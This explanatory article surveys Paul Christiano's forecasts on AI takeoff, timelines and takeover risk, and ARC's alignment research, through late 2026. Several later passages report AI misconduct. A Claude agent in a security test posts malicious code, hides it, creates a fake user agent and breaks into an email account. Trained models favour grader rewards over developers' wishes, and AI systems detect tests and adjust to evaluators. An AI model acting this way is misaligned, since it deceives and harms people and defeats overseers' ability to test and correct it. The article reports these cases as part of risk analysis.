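In 2018 Christiano estimated the probability that one AI developer would gain a decisive strategic advantage at perhaps 1/4, and thought others might say 2/3. He didn't think either figure amounted to confidence about the outcome, and wanted policies that would work in both cases. He added that a military could make such an advantage more likely by aiming for it.

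A gradual takeoff gives people more chances to learn. In a fast takeoff, someone presses a button once and the AI either destroys the world or doesn't. In Christiano's version, people press a new button every day, and a mistake does limited damage until about the 60th press, when it could end the world. Learning this way assumes that the early failures resemble the fatal one. Yudkowsky thought they might not, because an AI that could only partly hide its actions would behave well until it could hide them completely.

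But in a gradual takeoff, developers have less freedom to choose how they use AI. A developer far ahead of everyone else could secure its position with one well-defined task, and would only have to make its AI safe for that task. Without such a lead, developers have to make AI safe for whatever people want to use it for, while competing with everyone else's AI. Any agreement between them has to last for years and cover the armies, police forces and businesses that use AI as well as the companies that build it. On the other hand, the military importance of AI would be less obvious, so governments might leave its development to private companies.

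Some people argued that alignment researchers should plan for a fast takeoff even if it is unlikely, because in a slow one others will have time to do the work. Christiano thought this made early work at most about twice as valuable in the fast case. He found the similar argument for planning for AI to arrive early much stronger, and it was one of his reasons for studying prosaic AI. A year's head start in research shrinks as others catch up, and would hardly matter if AI took 50 years to arrive.

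### When AI would arrive

Christiano told 80,000 Hours in 2018 that human labour had about a 15% chance of being obsolete within ten years and a 35% chance within 20. He expected a few very strange years before then, and thought people might permanently lose control a year or two before human labour became obsolete. He was very unsure of these numbers and expected to revise them.

He also thought there was a somewhat less than 50% chance that the deep-learning boom would continue without a setback until it produced human-level AI. But he thought a one-third or one-half chance of something so important justified a lot of investment, and that people who enjoy predicting the end of bubbles tend to forget this. He also warned against judging AI by what it still can't do, because there would be things that only humans could do "until the very end".

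The 2023 figures, 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040, describe a different event from the earlier forecast. Patel had asked when there would be an AI able to build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures most of a star's energy. That would take an enormous amount of industry, and Christiano said AI would probably have to be doing human jobs within three or four years to manage it by 2030. His 15% therefore corresponds to AI replacing human workers by about 2027, close to the 15% by 2028 he had given five years earlier.

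His forecast moved surprisingly little in the years when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, perhaps partly because he hadn't updated it. He told Patel that the numbers were six to nine months old and that the 40% was probably older than ChatGPT. His reasoning in the interview implied something nearer 60% by 2040, and he didn't know which figure he would endorse after more thought.

By November 2026 Christiano had changed his mind. He told Patel (2026) in a second interview, *Paul Christiano*, that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow down. In 2018 he had given half that probability for a less powerful system and a later date. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that his reasons included the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about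 a month.

### The forecasts against late 2026

The 2018 forecast for human labour can't be scored until 2028, but the Remote Labor Index gives some indication of progress. It measures how often AI completes real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best system scored 2.5% in October 2025, when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Human labour is not obsolete, but these results should not much surprise a forecaster who thought AI might go from having large economic effects to doing everything in two years.

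This is only weak evidence for gradual takeoff. As Christiano expected, AI passed through the middle of the scale instead of jumping from useless to superhuman, but it did so very quickly. An average over many kinds of project would also hide a sudden jump in any one of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has the same limitation. It had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten the previous record by five points, or about four months' progress at the earlier rate.

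Both sides would have predicted most of this. Yudkowsky described his view as "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply", and said that he and Christiano would both forecast the near future by extending straight lines. Steady progress in 2026 therefore can't settle whether the final stage will be gradual or sharp.

Economic growth doesn't separate them yet either. World output has grown by far less than 19% a year, as Yudkowsky expected and as Christiano would expect before takeoff had properly begun. But if superintelligence arrives by late 2027 and transforms the economy soon afterwards, as in Christiano's latest forecast, output will have little time to double over four years first. That could well be a fast takeoff by the definition in his own essay.

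His forecast about hardware prices was better. In 2018 he expected demand for AI to make computers very expensive, and thought buyers might be unable to get chips at the official price if prices were slow to adjust. Something like this has happened to memory chips. In December 2026, Android Authority cited the market research firm IDC as saying that supply agreements and AI orders had tied up about half of the available capacity. IDC expected the average smartphone to cost about 29% more in 2026, a far smaller increase than the tenfold rises Christiano had imagined.

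In 2021 Christiano predicted that Nvidia, which he thought sold its AI chips at ten times their cost, would lose ground to other companies exposed to AI. He offered the chip manufacturer TSMC as a comparison. Nvidia's shares instead rose far more than TSMC's over the next four years.

Comparing AI to animals was also a poor guide to which work AI would do first. Christiano expected early systems to transform manufacturing, warehouses and construction, since even simple animals are good at controlling their bodies. Instead, the most striking progress came in writing, programming and mathematics. He had suggested that AI matching a lizard or a mouse could serve as a warning sign, though he worried that mouse-level AI would come too late to give much warning. By 2026 AI was proving new theorems, so its progress was clear whether or not it could do everything a mouse can.

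## Risk estimates and research after 2018

In 2018 Christiano thought misaligned AI would be very bad, but not always a total loss. A listener had asked 80,000 Hours what would happen if several firms or countries built powerful AI at about the same time and only some of it was aligned. Christiano's default guess was that if 10% of the AI systems were aligned, people would keep about 10% of the value they would have had if all of them were aligned.

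Christiano guessed that if a tenth of AI systems were aligned, they would have about a one-in-ten chance of winning everything in a fight, or would get about a tenth of the resources by bargaining. He didn't much mind which happened. He expected AI to become better than humans at avoiding war in the long run, though it might learn to fight before it learned diplomacy. His guess assumes that aligned systems are as effective as the rest. If alignment makes AI less effective, as his argument about competition suggests, the aligned tenth would get less than a tenth of the resources.

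### Could unaligned AI be worth having?

Christiano also doubted that a future run by unaligned AI would necessarily be worthless. Some machine-learning researchers thought people should be happy for a sophisticated AI to follow its own drives, much as they considered humans an improvement on bacteria. Alignment researchers often dismissed this view. Christiano thought neither side had faced how hard the question was, and he ranked it first on his list of problems in moral philosophy.

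Christiano argued that at least some unaligned AI could be as good as aligned AI. If we simulated a planet like the early Earth and let evolution run, the creatures that emerged would have different values from ours, but we would have different values too if our own evolution had gone slightly differently. Someone who didn't know which of these species they would belong to would have no reason to prefer humans.

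Wiblin asked why anyone who does know their own values should care about this. Christiano answered by describing a kind of swap, in which many civilisations run such simulations and each hands its world only to a simulated civilisation that would have done the same. On average, every set of values loses one world and gains another, and nobody has to risk a failed attempt at alignment. He called this "super weird" and said that nobody could actually run it. The argument doesn't show that the AI that developers are likely to build would be valuable. But if some kinds of unaligned AI would be valuable, knowing which ones would give people a plan B.

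It would only be a plan B, because an AI future half as good as a human one would still be half as bad as extinction. Christiano feared that people would face the question at the worst possible time. Developers can train AI to be likeable and persuasive, so systems with worthless goals might argue convincingly for property and self-determination. He and Wiblin agreed that people could care about an AI's welfare without giving it control of the future, but Christiano doubted that public debate would separate the two issues.

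He returned to the subject in October 2023, when he told Patel that he wouldn't dismiss the possibility that mistreating existing AI systems mattered. If AI systems turned out to be more than tools, he thought companies shouldn't build huge numbers of them to make money. He also doubted that people would be ready to hand the future to AI even in 100 years.

### Three routes to a good outcome

In the 2019 interview, Christiano described three ways the transition to powerful AI could go well. People could solve alignment on paper before they build very powerful systems. Failing that, they could rely on trial and error, testing AI in exotic situations and fixing whatever goes wrong. If that didn't work either, they could hold back, by using AI only for narrow purposes or waiting until they were much better at coordinating.

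Wiblin and Harris record his estimate that there was more than a one-third chance of a good outcome even if the first two routes failed completely. This estimate applies only to the worst case, in which everything depends on restraint. Later in the interview he gave a 10% chance of losing most of the future's value. Using exactly one third, the two figures would imply about a 15% chance of that worst case, since two thirds of 15% is 10%. He didn't do this calculation himself, and the numbers are too rough to support a firm conclusion.

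His shift towards corrigibility made trial and error more promising, because developers can afford mistakes that people can still correct.

Wiblin's concern about restraint was that the developer most confident that its AI is safe will probably deploy first, and is probably wrong. Christiano replied that clear near misses would make it easier to agree on the danger. He also thought agreement would be easier if progress depended on enormous computing clusters, because only a few organisations could spend the tens of billions of dollars required. If clever algorithms mattered more, there might be little time between alignment problems becoming obvious and becoming catastrophic.

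Wiblin also raised an objection from Ben Garfinkel, who had questioned many of the arguments for working on AI risk. Garfinkel argued that although electricity changed the world, a small group in the 19th century could probably have done little to steer it. Christiano answered that alignment is an unusually well-defined problem, so people can work on it directly. He knew of no past case in which a similarly reasonable argument had led to disappointment, but he had looked into only a few.

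### The disagreement with Pushmeet Kohli

Pushmeet Kohli, a DeepMind researcher who had appeared on the podcast earlier in 2019, was more optimistic. In Wiblin's summary, Kohli thought that alignment problems come up throughout machine learning and that developers would gradually fix them, so he saw no sharp line between safety research and ordinary work on making AI reliable.

Christiano agreed that people would probably solve the problem, and thought there was a good chance they would even if nobody worked on it out of concern for the long-term future. But he didn't think ordinary product work helped much, because it brings both useful and dangerous AI closer. On average, it affects when they arrive more than how things turn out.

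Kohli had also compared alignment to getting another person to understand what you mean. Christiano thought this was a different problem, because a very capable AI might understand what people want and still not be trying to help them. Companies have to solve the communication problem before their products are useful, but if an AI isn't trying to help, that might not hurt sales until the AI is powerful. Christiano did share Kohli's enthusiasm for adversarial testing and for verification, which tries to prove that a system can't fail in certain ways.

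### The 10% estimate

Eight days after the 2019 interview came out, Christiano used 10% for a different quantity, saying in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* that failure to align AI made the future 10% worse in expectation. A 10% chance of losing everything would have that effect, but a 10% chance of losing 60% of the future's value would make it only 6% worse. He said he had made up the 10% figure and that it should be higher if AI arrived soon.

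Christiano was more optimistic than most alignment researchers. One of his reasons was that very few problems can be this serious. If 100 separate problems each took away a tenth of the future's remaining value, only about 0.003% of the original value would be left. This is a reason for initial scepticism about any claim this large, though it is only weak evidence about AI in particular.

His other reason was that several things would have to go wrong. He compared this to failing a series of "saving throws", the dice rolls that let a player escape harm in some games. The problem might not be real, ordinary effort might fix it, researchers might solve it on paper, or people might refuse to build AI that would destroy what they value. He put the odds at about two to one that the problem was real. If each of the other three throws had a 50% chance of failing, all four would fail about 8% of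 the time.

But the throws are not independent. A society too incompetent to solve the problem is also more likely to be bad at holding back. If failing one throw raised the chance of failing each of the next two to 75%, the chance of failing all three would be about 19%. Christiano acknowledged the correlation, but also thought strength in one area could make up for weakness in another.

Christiano told AI Impacts what might change his mind. It would be bad news if, despite some effort to prevent this, an AI behaved well only so that people would trust it until it could betray them. It would also be bad news if AI learned things its overseers didn't know and used them to earn high scores for harmful results.

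### Research at ARC

Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to do more theoretical research. In *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’*, Bove (2023) quotes his explanation that OpenAI wasn't the best place for it. At ARC he looked for the kind of on-paper solution he had found most appealing in 2019.

ARC began with the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. Its report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021) describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens. The AI knows about the theft, but everything looks fine to the people watching.

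Developers could train the AI to answer "Is the diamond still there?" on cases where they know the answer. An AI that reports its own beliefs would get all of these right, but so would one that reports what a person watching the camera would believe. The two give different answers only when the camera image is misleading, and developers can't label those cases correctly because the image misleads them too.

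ARC's next idea was to find formal explanations of a model's behaviour. Normally the camera shows a diamond because there is a diamond in the vault. If developers had an explanation of how this works inside the model, they could notice when the model predicted the same image for a different reason, even if they couldn't tell that the thief's picture was fake.

A mathematical proof would be unrealistic for a large neural network, so ARC wanted a looser kind of explanation that a computer could still check. In *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), written for ARC, Eric Neyman asks whether such explanations exist in a much simpler setting.

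Some circuits scramble strings of 30 bits without losing any information. About a million (2²⁰) of the possible inputs to such a circuit end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambles them randomly, each has a one in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,024 of them should do so. The chance that none does is roughly e⁻¹⁰²⁴, a decimal with more than 400 zeros before its first nonzero digit. If somebody finds a circuit where none does, it almost certainly has some hidden structure.

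Neyman's conjecture is that every such circuit has a reasonably short explanation that a computer can check quickly. For 99% of random circuits, the check must also reject every proposed explanation. ARC published the conjecture without a proof. Even a proof would not show how to find the explanations, or that the idea works for neural networks trained on real data.

In early 2026 ARC released *AlgZoo*, a collection of neural networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. ARC thought it more or less fully understood a network with 32 parameters, but it had failed to reach that understanding of one with 432. Large language models have billions of parameters, so this research is still very far from working on the systems it is meant to make safe.

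### The estimates of 2023

Christiano appeared on the Bankless podcast episode *How to Solve AI Alignment with Paul Christiano* in April 2023. Bove reports that Christiano gave a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people die. He also said the chance of "doom" shortly after AI reached human level might be as high as 50%. The two figures are compatible because "doom" includes disasters in which AI doesn't take over and outcomes that most people survive.

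He separated these possibilities in a post the same month. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* reproduces his figures. He put the chance of AI takeover at 22%, with 15% from AI that people build and 7% from later AI built by other AI. He gave a 20% chance that most people would die within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future in the same period.

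| Date | Source | Event | Estimate | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | Wiblin and Harris | Good outcome | More than 1/3 | Theory and trial and error both fail |
| August 2019 | Wiblin and Harris | Losing most of the future's value through misaligned AI | About 10% | None |
| August 2019 | AI Impacts | Average loss of the future's value through misaligned AI | About 10% | None, but higher if AI arrives soon |
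| April 2023 | Bove, from the Bankless interview | AI takeover in which many or most people die | 10–20% | None |
| April 2023 | Bove, from the Bankless interview | "Doom" | Up to about 50% | Shortly after human-level AI |
| April 2023 | *Graphical Representations*, from his post | AI takeover | 22% | None |
| April 2023 | *Graphical Representations*, from his post | Most people die | 20% | Within ten years of powerful AI |
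| April 2023 | *Graphical Representations*, from his post | Irreversibly worse future | 46% | Within ten years of powerful AI |

The three figures from the post overlap, so they can't be added together. The 46% includes the 22% chance of takeover. It also includes a 9% chance that most people die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war, and a 15% chance of other permanent damage, such as a lasting dystopia. The 20% chance of most people dying consists of the same 9% and an 11% chance that most people die because of a takeover. So Christiano thought that in about half of takeovers, most people would survive for at least ten years. He thought AI might care about humans a little, even if it didn't do what they wanted.

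The table doesn't show his estimate rising from 10% to 46%, because the 2019 figures cover only misaligned AI, while the 46% includes war and human folly as well. Christiano also warned that his numbers had about half a significant figure, and that he might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% the next. The best-known figures from his interview with Patel that October are forecasts of when powerful AI would arrive, so they don't belong in this comparison.

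### The warning of November 2026

After 2023 Christiano headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. By November 2026 he was head of ARC and had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. That month he gave the Hinton Lectures, an annual series in Toronto hosted by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes what Christiano called his most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years".

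Christiano defined a takeover as AI systems controlling what happens on Earth, as humans do now. Donald Trump would be no more able to stop them than an ordinary person is to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but his definition doesn't require it.

He told Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without serious precautions. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) reports that he put the risk over three years near 50% if AI companies failed to take proactive steps.

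In 2023 he had also put the chance of a takeover by AI that people build at about 50%, assuming nobody tried to prevent it. That condition isn't quite the same as the 2026 one, but it is the closest match among his earlier estimates. The clearest difference is that the 2026 figure has a deadline three years away, while the 2023 figure had none. Much of the new alarm therefore seems to come from his belief that superintelligence could arrive very soon.

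Christiano's explanation of the danger starts with how developers train AI. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that he and Hinton argue that training on people's ratings rewards a system for getting high scores, which is different from wanting to help. Christiano described this problem in 2018 with the approval button, and AI systems are now learning to exploit it.

Christiano's example was a test of Anthropic's Claude by the UK AI Security Institute. To complete a challenge, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When a person blocked it, the agent hid what it had done and created a second agent, which posed as a user and argued that the request was reasonable. The first agent also broke into the email account of the person who maintained the code.

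This is the kind of behaviour he had told AI Impacts would be bad news, though it only partly matches what he described. The agent lied and broke into an account to finish a task it had been given, which shows that an AI can treat people as obstacles without having a lasting goal of its own. The incident doesn't show that the agent had such a goal, or that it had behaved well earlier to win trust.

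*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026) gives more systematic evidence. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run. They taught each version that its grader would reward one behavior while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions chose the behavior the grader would reward more often than earlier ones did. Because the versions came from the same run, this is good evidence that the training itself increased the tendency. But the run included no safety training, and choosing the rewarded behavior in an experiment is far less extreme than taking over the world.

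Some critics reject the whole scenario. Bove quotes Yann LeCun, then at Meta, who wrote in 2023 that it was "utterly impossible" for AI to develop dangerous, uncontrollable abilities overnight. But Christiano's argument doesn't depend on an overnight change. In 2023 he thought that if AI killed people, it would most likely do so after they had deployed it everywhere, and a year of rapid progress would be enough for the scenario in his 2026 warning.

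Kohli's 2019 position is a more serious challenge. An AI that cheats is a bad product, so companies have commercial reasons to fix the cheating, and they learn from each failure what to fix. Christiano partly agrees. According to Patel, he expects better graders and fixes for cheating to help with the next few generations of models. The disagreement is over whether the same methods will keep working once AI is much more capable than the people checking it.

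Companies also need to know whether a fix has worked. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Gibbs (2026) reports Christiano's point that AI systems can detect when someone is testing them, and already adjust their behaviour to what the evaluator seems to want. A company might therefore see less cheating in its tests without having made the AI any more honest. Christiano also warned that an AI resisting control could recruit human allies and set governments, companies and the public against each other. People might not know whether they were seeing an AI out of control or a government abusing its power.

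Christiano now wants developers to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. "I think they should stop that right now," Constantin quotes him as saying. He fears that if a company noticed its AI going wrong and slowed down, China could steal the model and carry on. He had already worried in 2019 that fast progress in algorithms would leave little time to react. OpenAI would be among the companies that had to stop, though he told Patel that he was speaking as a private citizen.

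Christiano doesn't claim to have a solution ready for when development resumes. He thinks no single existing approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control. He told Patel he hopes AI systems will work out how to do this while they are rapidly becoming more powerful.
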